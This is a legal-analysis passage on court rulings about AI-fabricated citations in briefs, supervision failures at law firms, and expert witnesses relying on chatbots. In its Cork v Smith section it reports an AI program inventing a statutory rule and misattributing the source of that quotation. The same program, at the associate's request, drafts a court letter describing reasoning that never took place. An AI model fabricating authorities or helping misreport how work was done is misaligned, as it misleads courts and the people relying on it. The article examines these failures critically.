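Affable has a better argument on causation, because the default judgment resulted directly from its lawyer's conduct. It would still have to show that a defence would probably have defeated the claim or reduced the award. Torres Campos would have to prove that the trial court would probably have let him see the dog if no fake cases had been cited, and then persuade a malpractice court to value the lost visits in money. A client may be able to recover smaller losses, such as the fee for a worthless brief or the cost of hiring another lawyer to repair the damage, without showing that the original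 case would have succeeded.

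## Lawyers who signed filings they had not checked

Several lawyers often sign a brief, though usually only one of them did the research. If that lawyer took false cases from an AI system, the judge has to decide what the other signers should have done. The rulings on this question are sanctions rulings, not malpractice judgments. In the main ones, the other signers did not know that a colleague had used AI, so the judges were assessing only their failure to check.

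### Wadsworth v. Walmart

Stephanie and Matthew Wadsworth sued Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes over a fire. In January 2025 their lawyers filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to keep certain evidence from the jury. The motions cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One of the lawyers, Rudwin Ayala of the national injury firm Morgan & Morgan, had uploaded his draft to the firm's in-house AI platform and asked it to "add more case law". He did not look up the cases it supplied.

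The motions also carried the electronic signatures of his supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, and the local counsel, Taly Goody, though neither had seen them. Local counsel are lawyers admitted to the court who sponsor colleagues from elsewhere for a single case. In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (2025), Morgan said that Ayala had fifteen years' experience and that nobody had raised concerns about his work. He argued that no one could reasonably have foreseen such a lawyer filing a motion without checking it. He added that he would have required full verification if he had known that AI was involved.

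In *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Wyoming found that all three lawyers had violated Rule 11. Judge Kelly Rankin reasoned that a signature certifies that the signer has read the document and made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The Supreme Court had called this duty nondelegable in 1989. Rankin compared the signers to people who are bound by a contract they signed without reading. He did not need to decide whether Morgan and Goody had approved these particular signatures, because they knew that Ayala added their names to filings and had let him do so. He also did not need to find bad faith, which *Mata* had required, because the Tenth Circuit applies an objective test.

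Rankin also considered whether a check would have caught the fake cases. Even a reader who knew nothing about AI could have noticed that they had no page references, and that citations in a database format gave only a year where the database supplies a full date.

Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. He fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. He called Morgan's reliance on Ayala "understandable", so trust in a colleague reduced the fine but did not excuse the violation. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts judge refused in May 2026 to let Morgan appear in another case because he had not shown that he had learned from his mistakes in Wyoming.

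### Johnson v. Dunn

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. In May 2025 Dunn's lawyers at Butler Snow filed two motions containing five false citations. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had obtained them from ChatGPT and inserted them into drafts by William Cranford, who worked under him. Cranford corrected the grammar, signed the motions and filed them. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, skimmed one motion and did not read the other.

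The group's habits left nobody to catch a senior lawyer's mistake. Cranford did not usually check citations that his supervisors added. Lunsford did not expect him to, and assumed that whoever added a citation had verified it.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama had to use the court's inherent authority because Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions. That authority requires bad faith or something equivalent, and she found that all three lawyers met the test. Reeves had ignored his firm's repeated warnings about AI, and the other two had made no effort to verify anything. Lunsford, one of those two, had also asked to skip the hearing before finding out how serious the problem was.

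Butler Snow asked for leniency because real cases supported the same legal points, but Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck". She disqualified the three from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She also made them send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She did not fine them. She reasoned that if fines deterred lawyers, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite, and that a fine means little when the client keeps the lawyer on. Alabama's attorney general still wanted to keep Lunsford.

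She released two other Butler Snow lawyers whose names were on the motions. Daniel Chism, an associate, had received the drafts but had not worked on them, and there was no sign that he had let anyone use his signature. Cranford had added Lynette Potter's name by mistake.

The finding against Cranford and Lunsford is open to question. Both believed that the citations were real, and in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, simple recklessness is not bad faith. Their trust had also usually been justified. Butler Snow hired another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in the lawyers' federal filings since April 2023, and that firm found no more fabrications. Five fabrications in 2,400 citations is about one in 480, so at three minutes per citation and $300 an hour, checking them all would cost about $7,200 for each fake found.

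But Cranford did not need to check every citation. A chatbot's fake citations tend to appear in groups, and Manasco observed that a spot check of the citations Reeves had added would quickly have exposed the problem. The check would have taken a few minutes per motion, so the omission is hard to defend even as ordinary carelessness.

### Dividing the blame in Kansas and Delaware

In February 2026 Judge Julie Robinson had to divide responsibility among five lawyers for Lexos, a company suing Overstock over patents on website cursors. Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with thirty years' experience, had asked ChatGPT to write an order in his client's favour as if it were a judge. He put the authorities it supplied into a brief without checking them, and some of them also went into a second brief.

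The US District Court for the District of Kansas, in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), held that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11 but penalised them differently. Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, and Kenneth Kula had not read either brief, and neither accepted that he had done anything wrong. David Cooper, the local counsel, read both on the day they were due but did not check the citations. He apologised and gave up sponsoring outside lawyers for a year. Michael Doell, an associate, had made small edits to the draft by Seth, the fifth lawyer, but nobody expected him to question a senior lawyer's research. Judge Robinson thought Doell's superiors had put him in an "untenable position" and gave him only the public admonishment that all five received.

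| Role | *Wadsworth* | *Johnson* | *Lexos* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI | $3,000 fine, removed from the case | Disqualified, reprimanded, referred to the bar | $5,000 fine, removed from the case, told to report himself to regulators |
| Senior lawyer who checked no citations | $1,000 fine | Disqualified, reprimanded, referred to the bar | $3,000 fine for each of two |
| Local counsel | $1,000 fine | None involved | $1,000 fine |
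| Subordinate | None involved | Cranford, who signed and filed: same as his seniors | Doell, who made small edits: admonished only |

A Delaware ruling in November 2026 was more lenient to local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers, including the local counsel, had broken professional conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. Cooper could have said the same in Kansas, and he still paid $1,000, so a lawyer who receives a draft late cannot count on escaping a fine.

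Local counsel can also pay far more. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case described in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, a federal judge ordered local counsel to pay more than $14,000, or 15 per cent of the defendants' fees for the tainted briefing. The judge had warned local counsel to take a meaningful part in the case. Robinson explained that courts care about this role because visiting lawyers in Kansas cannot file documents themselves, and a local lawyer's signature gives their work a presumption of legitimacy.

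### When a lawyer may trust a colleague's draft

None of these judges accepted trust alone as a reasonable inquiry. Ayala's experience did not excuse Morgan, and a decade of working with Reeves did not excuse Lunsford. Joe and Kula pointed to their firm's ban on AI, but the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked at a different firm. Relying on a well-regarded research product is no safer an excuse. In a Pennsylvania case, eight fake citations came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026).

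Some rulings suggest that a signer who makes a partial effort to check a filing could be treated less harshly. Rankin wrote that "some inquiry" by Morgan or Goody might have made theirs a closer case. Manasco criticised Lunsford for not even asking someone else to check, which implies that assigning the task to a named person would have helped him, at least against a charge of bad faith. *Noland* is stricter and requires the responsible attorney to personally read and verify every citation.

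Requiring every signer to check every citation would be wasteful. Take the earlier example of a brief with a 64 per cent chance of containing a fake citation, $20,000 of damage if it does and a $300 cost of checking. Suppose each check has a 95 per cent chance of catching the problem, independently of the others. The first check prevents about $12,200 of expected damage, the second about $600 and the third about $30. Only the first two checks are worth their cost, and *Lexos* had five signers.

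This objection would have helped Morgan or Kula if a colleague had done the first check, but both relied on a check that nobody had done. Robinson also pointed out that lawyers who have not reviewed a document can leave their names off it. If lawyers did so, a signature would be better evidence that the signer had reviewed the document.

A malpractice court might accept one lawyer's check on behalf of the whole team, as it might accept a check by a good paralegal. The client would still have to prove a loss. A loss was at least plausible in *Wadsworth*, because Rankin thought the family had essentially lost the chance to file meritorious motions.

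### When the firm pays

Under Rule 11, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in "exceptional circumstances", which the rule does not define. Rankin nonetheless took no action against Morgan & Morgan. The firm had trained its staff not to use the platform as Ayala did, and after the incident it added a warning that users must acknowledge. Ayala and his colleagues had also paid the defendants' costs of answering the motions.

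That was generous to the firm, which had built the tool and introduced it, with a training session, only about two months before the filing. According to Morgan, Ayala had mistakenly thought the tool was fully capable of researching and drafting briefs.

Butler Snow had a stronger case. Since 2023 its policy had required written permission to use AI for research and full checks of the results, and Reeves admitted breaking that policy. Manasco was also using a power that applied only if the firm itself had acted in bad faith, and she found no bad faith by the firm.

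Judges have ordered other firms to pay. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a 2026 case from Manasco's district, the judge suspended a lawyer for three months, disqualified him and his firm, and ordered them to pay more than $47,000, according to the UIC Law Library. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois judge ordered a firm to pay $49,500 and its lawyer $10,000. Most of this money reimbursed opponents for their legal fees. It is reasonable for a firm to cover those fees, even if fining the lawyer is enough to punish the mistake.

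A firm that escapes sanctions can still be liable to its client. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, even when they have good policies, so Butler Snow's policy would be a weak defence to a malpractice claim based on Reeves's carelessness.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, explains how its model conduct rules apply to generative AI. It is guidance and does not bind courts, but Robinson quoted it at length on supervision. Lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on the permitted uses of AI. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that the people they supervise comply, and must ensure that those people are trained in what the tools can do, where the tools fail and how to use them ethically.

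Robinson found that Joe's firm fell short of this because it banned AI but described no training, enforcement or procedure for verifying citations. She was equally unimpressed by Seth's promise never to use AI to find cases again, because it did not address competence or checking.

Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not reread every contract if they have already tested the tool on a sample and found its summaries accurate. A tool designed for legal work may need less checking than a general chatbot, particularly if the lawyer has experience with its results. This approach is sensible when there are too many outputs to verify one by one. It does little to help a lawyer who cites cases they have not read, because courts expect lawyers to check each authority they cite, and specialist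 tools can also produce fakes, as one did in the Pennsylvania case.

### Certificates and AI policies

Judges increasingly ask for documents as well as fines. Robinson ordered Seth and Joe to file certificates describing how their firms would ensure accurate citations. A federal judge in Maine told a lawyer to take a course and create "clear procedures" at her firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). In the Pennsylvania case, one lawyer had to pay $4,000 and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026).

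Some judges have adopted rules to prevent unchecked filings. Law360's *Judges AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes a policy that José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, adopted in May 2025. Anyone filing a document must identify the parts that AI generated, name the tools and certify that all citations have been checked.

The best argument for these rules is that they alert colleagues to AI use they did not know about. Morgan, Cranford and Cooper all signed without knowing that AI had supplied the cases. If Ayala had needed to attach a disclosure, Morgan might have learned in time to order the verification he said he would have required. A written procedure can also make a particular person responsible for checking citations. After the scandal, Butler Snow promised to review every authority before filing, which would prevent citations from going unchecked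 because of what Cranford and Lunsford each assumed. A lawyer who falsely certifies that the citations were checked will also find it harder to claim an innocent oversight.

However, a signature under Rule 11 already certifies reasonable inquiry, and Morgan, Joe and Kula signed without reading the documents. A lawyer who does that could also sign a second statement unread. Reeves knowingly ignored his firm's policy, and Lunsford never received the request for permission that it required. The UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases involving AI errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, despite Rule 11's certification requirement.

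A certificate about citations can also be accurate even though the brief misstates the law. In a February 2026 passage that Calvert quotes, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks around invented quotations in a brief but left the false legal propositions in place.

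In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, an August 2026 patent case, a lawyer filed an AI-drafted brief with genuine citations, but one page contradicted his client's position. He had edited the draft out of order and missed that page. Judge Choe-Groves declined to sanction him because he had disclosed the error quickly and taken responsibility. He could honestly have certified that every case existed, but he would have found the mistake only by reading the whole brief.

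The paperwork is most likely to help when a lawyer cannot complete it without checking the cases. A log showing who opened each case, when, and which passage supports the brief would take time to fake, and a court could check it later. Robinson's order came closer to this than a bare promise because it required specific procedures, but she did not require the firms to show afterwards that they had followed them.

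## Cork v Smith: a failure of supervision at a London law firm

British courts have seen fewer invented citations than American ones. By October 2026, a barrister's tracker listed 81 confirmed or suspected cases in UK courts, while Charlotin's worldwide database had reached 2,149, according to Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026). The English case Cork v Smith has an unusually complete record of how a false legal rule got past two senior lawyers. The judge was deciding whether solicitors who had misled him should face further action, so the judgment is neither a negligence judgment nor a disciplinary one. He applied principles that a more senior court had set out a year earlier.

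### The duty to check in Ayinde v Haringey

In June 2025 the Divisional Court, a panel of the High Court, dealt with two sets of false citations together. In the first case, Haringey Law Centre, a charity, was helping Frederick Ayinde challenge a London council that had not given him temporary housing. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a solicitor relied on legal research by his own client, who was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. Eighteen of the 45 citations put to the court were to cases that did not exist, and one of the fake authorities had the name of the judge who was reading the papers.

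In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) held that lawyers who research the law with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. Her examples included two free sources, the government's legislation database and the National Archives' collection of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, which Sharp considered no different from relying on a trainee's work.

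Under that comparison, AI does not change the standard, but the standard remains rather vague. Few partners read every case that a good trainee cites. Ayinde's solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, had never checked barristers' citations because it had not occurred to him that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist. Sharp referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. She asked it to consider his inadequate response after the council's lawyer told him the cases were fake, and whether he had made sure that Forey was competent to do the work. She did not list his original failure to look up the cases, although she left the regulator free to consider other matters.

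Sharp was stricter about the people who run firms and barristers' chambers. They must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands and meets these duties, and judges in later cases can ask whether they have done so. Professional bodies had already published plenty of guidance, but she thought the two cases showed that guidance alone was not enough.

Her judgment also lists what a court can do to a lawyer who files false material. It can criticise the lawyer publicly, order them to pay costs, strike out the case, refer them to their regulator, start contempt proceedings or send the papers to the police. Public criticism will rarely be enough by itself. Contempt carries up to two years in prison and requires more than carelessness, because the lawyer must have known the material was false or not honestly believed it was true.

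A wasted costs order makes a lawyer pay for expense caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct, so carelessness can be enough. Another judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, had already ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Forey denied using AI, and Ritchie could not tell whether she had, but he said that putting AI text into a court document without checking it would have been negligent. This suggests how an English judge would decide breach of duty, although Ritchie was compensating an opponent and not a client.

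### An invented rule

*Cork v Smith* began when Mark Smith, an insolvency practitioner, was changing firms and had to hand over several companies whose affairs he was managing or winding up. Judges usually approve such transfers without a hearing. The international law firm Pinsent Masons, acting for the applicants, also asked the court to grant Smith his "release", which would free him from liability for his work. On 20 March 2026 the court office passed on a question from the judge, who could find no express power to release a liquidator and asked what the firm was relying on.

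*Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, by Judge Mullen (2026), reconstructs the firm's reply from emails, messages and 59 pages of AI chats. A junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The program's first answer relied partly on rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which is about inspecting court files. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37, the one named in the application, and the program answered that rule 12.37(5) expressly covered release. That paragraph actually restricts who may apply when one of the people leaving office is an administrator, and does not cover release.

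The associate also asked the program what was in two sections of the Insolvency Act. The answer applied one of them to the wrong kind of liquidation. Checking the Act then would have shown that the program was unreliable, but the associate next asked for the exact words of rule 12.37(5). The program produced a convincing paragraph of statutory language, followed by a warning that the wording might not be exact and should be checked on legislation.gov.uk, the government's database. The associate, apparently without checking it, emailed the paragraph to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, and did not mention AI.

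On 30 March the associate had the program draft a letter to the court. The rest of the day went as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | The associate sends the draft to Poulton and to Steven Cottee, the supervising partner |
| 1.10pm | Cottee replies that it looks "good to go" |
| 2.10pm | Poulton confirms that the letter is "fine" |
| 2.27pm | The associate asks the program again for the exact words of the rule and gets the same text, with another warning |
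| 2.42pm | The program's last answer strongly recommends checking the rule on legislation.gov.uk |
| 2.51pm | The associate sends the letter to the court |

Between 2.27 and 2.42 the program tried to look up the rule and failed. The associate asked where the quotation had come from, and the program wrongly traced it to the associate's own earlier message. The associate then called the quotation a paraphrase. The program's last answer offered the options of quoting the real rule or removing the quotation marks and rewording the passage. It added that courts check such quotations and that verifying this one would take a few minutes. The associate removed the quotation marks but left the paragraph in italics, introduced by the words "provides as follows".

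### The letter that explained the error away

Mullen was surprised to learn of a power he had never noticed in a chapter of the rules he sometimes consulted. He looked up the paragraph on legislation.gov.uk and in a practitioners' textbook, read the neighbouring rules in case the number was wrong, and searched the Insolvency Rules for phrases from the letter. He found nothing and immediately suspected AI. On 14 April the court asked Pinsent Masons where the words came from.

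The associate took this question to the program too. It first answered that the nonexistent power was in rule 12.37(8). After the associate pasted in the full text of the real rule, the program correctly answered that the words did not exist and that the honest course was to admit this and withdraw the claim. It drafted a letter saying this, with an apology. The associate had the apology removed, then asked for an explanation of why the firm had cited rule 12.37(5), and the program wrote one.

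Poulton was meanwhile messaging the associate to ask where the text had come from. She added that if it was a summary, the letter should explain that. The associate agreed that it was a summary, and Poulton replied that they should describe it as "a summary conclusion drawn from X Y and Z" and apologise for the confusion. The associate pasted her message into the program, which replaced X, Y and Z with real provisions. The resulting letter described legal reasoning that nobody had done. The program's notes on the draft included advice to make sure that this part matched what had really happened.

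Mullen could not accept the explanation. He ordered the lawyers responsible to explain themselves in witness statements and to attend a hearing. He later wrote that if the firm had given the true reason and apologised, he might have done no more than ensure that it met its clients' costs.

### What the supervisors saw and assumed

Poulton had been a solicitor since 2018. She knew the associate sometimes used AI but not that they had used it here, and she told the court she had been unaware of AI hallucinations. She had once searched the Insolvency Act for a power to release liquidators and found none. When the associate produced one, she assumed they had found something she had missed, which seemed plausible because other judges had granted release. She did not look up the rule. On 30 March she only skimmed the letter because Cottee had already approved it.

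She was more careful with the second letter and checked the provisions it cited. The reference to rule 12.37(5) puzzled her, but she believed there had been a misunderstanding over presentation and approved the letter without referring it to Cottee.

Cottee had more than 25 years' experience and was responsible for supervising the other two. He took the quotation in the first letter at face value. It seems nobody told him about the court's second query, so he had no part in the reply.

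Pinsent Masons already had a written AI policy, which warned that outputs could be believable and "entirely fabricated". The policy required users to fact-check every output before relying on it, and an appropriately qualified person to check the accuracy of all client work produced with AI "in the usual way".

### The outcome for the firm and its lawyers

Mullen found at least a prima facie breach of the professional duties not to mislead the court and not to waste its time. His judgment serves as a public admonishment of Cottee, Poulton and the firm. He considered contempt proceedings against the two supervisors inappropriate because he accepted that they had believed the letters.

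The judge was more troubled by the associate, and doubted that they could have honestly believed the first letter after so many warnings. But he thought the chats suggested serious carelessness more than dishonesty. At one point the associate had told the program that "we don't want to mislead". Because the harm was limited and the associate was inexperienced, he left the matter to the SRA and did not name the associate. Pinsent Masons had already reported itself to the SRA, and the associate identified themselves to it after the hearing. The firm also paid its former clients' costs resulting from the court's query, including the cost of new solicitors. The clients got their transfer order, in slightly different terms.

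By early December 2026 the SRA had apparently announced no result. It received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and the Law Gazette reported that a number of investigations, some about supervision, were continuing. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) describes the harshest recent outcome, in which a registered foreign lawyer lost his right to practise after using misleading AI-generated quotations and citations. He had used them to defend himself against existing disciplinary charges, so his case is a poor guide to what the Pinsent Masons lawyers can expect.

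Mullen stressed that he was making no final findings of fact. Poulton and Cottee confirmed their statements on oath but were not cross-examined, and the associate gave no statement. It is also only an assumption that the associate never looked up the rule. That assumption is the more charitable one, since someone who had read the rule and still sent the letter could hardly have believed the letter was correct.

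No client sued for negligence. The clients would have had little to claim for, because they suffered only delay and costs that the firm agreed to cover. Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* (2026) still treats the case as a sign of professional negligence claims to come.

Breach would be harder to decide. Under the Bolam test, Cottee could call experts to testify that responsible partners accept statutory quotations from qualified colleagues without looking them up. Many probably do, and Mullen recognised that both supervisors might have expected a solicitor to quote only from an authoritative source. But *Bolitho* allows a judge to reject a practice that has no logical basis, and it is hard to justify not checking the quotation on a free web page when it was the firm's entire answer to a judge's question.

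### Why the policy, the warnings and the approvals all failed

Mason observes in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that the case alarmed law firm leaders because most earlier English cases had involved individuals using AI with little oversight. Pinsent Masons, by contrast, had a policy, an approved program and two layers of supervision.

The policy relied on the usual checks, which in practice meant reading the letter to see whether it made sense. The invented rule did make sense, because it was in the style of a real one and gave the answer the firm wanted. None of the clauses Mullen quotes required the associate to tell a supervisor that a draft came from AI, so Cottee and Poulton had no particular reason to suspect this quotation more than any other.

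The program's warnings reached only the associate, who already trusted it, and they understated the problem. The first flagged the exact wording as doubtful but presented the substance as correct, so a trusting reader might have thought that the worst result would be a slightly inaccurate quotation. This does not excuse the associate, since following the advice would have shown that the whole rule was invented. A tax tribunal had suggested that users could reduce the danger by telling an AI tool not to answer when unsure. In *Ayinde*, Sharp doubted that this would materially help. *Cork* supports that doubt, because the program's repeated warnings did not keep the false rule out of court.

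The two approvals amounted to less than one check, because Cottee relied on the associate and Poulton relied on Cottee. Suppose each supervisor would look up a quotation half the time. If they decide independently, a false quotation gets past both of them one time in four. If the second never looks once the first has approved, it gets past them half the time, as it would with only one supervisor. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026) describes the case as delegation that ended with an AI system, and nobody above the program repeated the research.

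Both supervisors had approved the letter before the associate called the quotation a paraphrase. The associate then changed the text without telling them, so the letter that reached the court differed slightly from the one they had approved. If the firm had required supervisors to review any change made after approval, they might have asked about the quotation.

Finally, a block transfer application has no opponent, whereas in *Mata* the airline's lawyers had found the fake cases. Mullen thought this left the court particularly exposed and made the lawyers' care more important.

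Smaller firms have had similar failures. Legal Futures described a dispute over the return of goods in which a paralegal researched the law with AI and a consultant solicitor signed a statement of truth without checking the documents it covered. The firm's director then filed a legal argument in her own name, which she claimed not to have reviewed. To reassure the judge, she submitted a new certificate from an online AI course, but the witness statement she attached it to ended with an out-of-date version of the statement of truth. In April 2026 the judge referred both solicitors to the SRA.

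In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration firm had to account for several false citations. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that the firm's senior solicitor, also its compliance officer, attributed the document to a part-time trainee working under supervision.

### What adequate supervision would have required

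Mullen described what should have happened at three stages. Beforehand, the supervisors should have made clear that the associate must check every reference an AI program supplied and, when reporting research, say whether they had used AI and checked the results. When the draft arrived, Cottee and Poulton should both have checked the quotation, and either check would have stopped the letter. After the court's second query, Poulton should have found out how the associate had produced the text before approving any explanation of it. Mullen thought the query should have alerted her to the risk of a hallucination.

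The regulator's general guidance is less demanding. The SRA's *Effective supervision*, in the version that applied when the firm sent the letters, allowed supervisors to review only a sample of low-risk, standardised work, and to check an experienced colleague less than a trainee. The SRA still described supervision arrangements as "necessary but not sufficient", and expected any check to cover whether the legal work was accurate. Block transfers are routine, so a partner could reasonably have left most of the paperwork to the associate. But the reply to the judge needed checking more than anything else that week, because it rested on one rule, contradicted Poulton's own earlier research, and was written by a recently qualified solicitor.

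The SRA rewrote this guidance in June 2026, after a Court of Appeal ruling on delegation, and added a passage on AI. The law firm Beale & Co says that assigning a supervisor or documenting a reporting line does not satisfy the regulator by itself. According to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, the SRA would reject an arrangement in which a solicitor with their own caseload reviews the work of ten paralegals every few months. In August the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which cites both *Ayinde* and *Cork*. Under the notice, supervisors may breach their own duties if false citations reach a court without adequate review. Firms that disregard the notice risk disciplinary action.

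### How easy the check was

Supervision was arguably easier than all this suggests. Mullen exposed the fabrication with a public website, a textbook and a word search, probably in a few minutes. Under the Hand formula, even the modest harm in this case would have justified the check, because the burden was tiny and the check was certain to work.

That is right about the first letter, which is why the supervisors would have struggled to defend themselves on breach. But Mullen had the advantage of knowing this part of the rules well enough to be surprised. A partner in another field would not have been, and a partner who approves dozens of letters a week cannot give each quotation the attention Mullen gave this one. Poulton had less excuse, because she had the same reason to be surprised as the judge but took it as a sign that her junior had done well.

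The same few minutes would not have settled the legal question behind the letter, which was whether a court can release a liquidator in a block transfer. The law on this is uncertain, and Mullen noted differing views. If the program's output had cited only real provisions to support the power, a supervisor would have had to work through the law to judge the argument.

A legal database would not have exposed the second letter either. Poulton looked up the provisions it cited, and they were real. Its account of how the first letter was written was false, and the evidence of that was in the associate's chats with the program. To find it, she had to ask the associate how they had done the research, without suggesting an answer.

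## Expert witnesses who could not explain an AI's answer

An expert witness who gives a damages figure or an opinion on the cause of an injury has to defend the method behind it as well as the conclusion, whereas a lawyer can defend a citation just by producing the case. Two American judges have applied this requirement to experts who used AI. Both were deciding whether to rely on the expert's evidence, not whether anyone had been negligent or deserved a penalty.

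### Matter of Weber

Owen Weber was the beneficiary of a family trust managed by his aunt, Susan Weber. The trust owned a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas, which she sold in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen argued that she should have sold it many years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, assumed a sale in 2004 that produced $250,000 and estimated what that sum would have earned in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. He cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot.

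Ranson could not remember what he had asked Copilot, and he could not say what sources it had used or how it produced its answer. He insisted that people in his field generally accept such tools for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication that supported this.

In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Jonathan Schopf of the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, describes asking Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021 (Schopf, 2024). The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. He accepted that the differences were small, but thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence.

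His experiment tested whether Copilot repeats itself, not whether it is accurate. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so some variation is normal, and three similar answers can all be wrong. The value of the investment is

V = $250,000 × (1 + g)^t

where g is the average annual growth rate and t is the number of years, here about 16.1. Copilot's first answer implies growth of about 8.6 per cent a year. Suppose that rate left out a fund fee of 0.2 per cent a year. The answer would then be about $30,000 too high, roughly ten times the gap between the highest and lowest of the three. Schopf noted that nobody had testified about whether Copilot allowed for fees or taxes.

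A spreadsheet containing the fund's published returns would have made that assumption visible, and the aunt's lawyers could have changed it and recalculated. Although the tool was opaque, Ranson could have shown the court how to do the calculation in a way that anyone could follow.

Schopf also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing. The *Frye* test, which New York takes from a 1923 case, requires a scientific technique to be generally accepted in its field. He contrasted Ranson's evidence with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court allowed evidence from DNA-analysis software. Experts there had explained the software's formulas and processes at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed articles about it.

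Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, objects that a special rule for AI was unnecessary. Experts already have to explain their methods, so a reminder to "show their work" would have been enough. The objection is persuasive in Ranson's case, because his evidence would have failed in the same way if he had used a calculator and couldn't remember what he had entered. But a disclosure rule has a separate use, because opponents can't question an expert about using a chatbot if they don't know the expert used one.

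The ruling carries limited weight as a precedent. Schopf had already rejected Ranson's damages evidence for reasons unrelated to AI. The calculations began more than three years before the trust owned the house, and the supplemental report left out the money from the actual sale. Ranson had also skipped the analysis he called the industry standard because it cost too much. Schopf also found that the aunt had not breached her duties, so there were no damages to calculate.

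### Kohls v. Ellison

Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images) to harm political candidates or influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies communication and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

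Hancock, unlike Ranson, could explain what had happened. He had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with a draft and had typed "[cite]" where he meant to add references later. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), the model filled those gaps with invented references, including one where he had intended to cite his own article. He did not notice them, and he had not checked the declaration with the software he normally uses to check references in his academic papers.

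In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's entire declaration in January 2025 because it contained fake citations, and did not let the attorney general replace it. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent and that Hancock stood by every proposition he had made, and she did not criticise him for using AI. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that the citations had shattered his credibility with the court. She admitted a similar declaration from another professor.

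Provinzino did not apply the full test for expert evidence because she was deciding whether to block a law temporarily before trial, and courts relax the test for such decisions. Her ruling therefore rests on credibility. It resembles the decisions about lawyers' briefs, because a few minutes with a library catalogue would have exposed the fake citations. In *Weber*, Ranson could not give the court any reason to think Copilot's figure was right, though nobody established that it was wrong.

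She also advised lawyers that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI to draft a declaration and how they verified what it produced. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) likewise advises lawyers to review their experts' reports carefully before submitting them. In *Weber*, where the judge estimated that Ranson had received at least $35,000 for his work, asking him what he had typed would have revealed the problem before he testified.

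### Unreliable evidence and careless conduct

Federal judges decide whether to admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the testimony must show that it will probably help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. Otherwise, the judge excludes the testimony, however careful the expert was and whether or not anyone was harmed.

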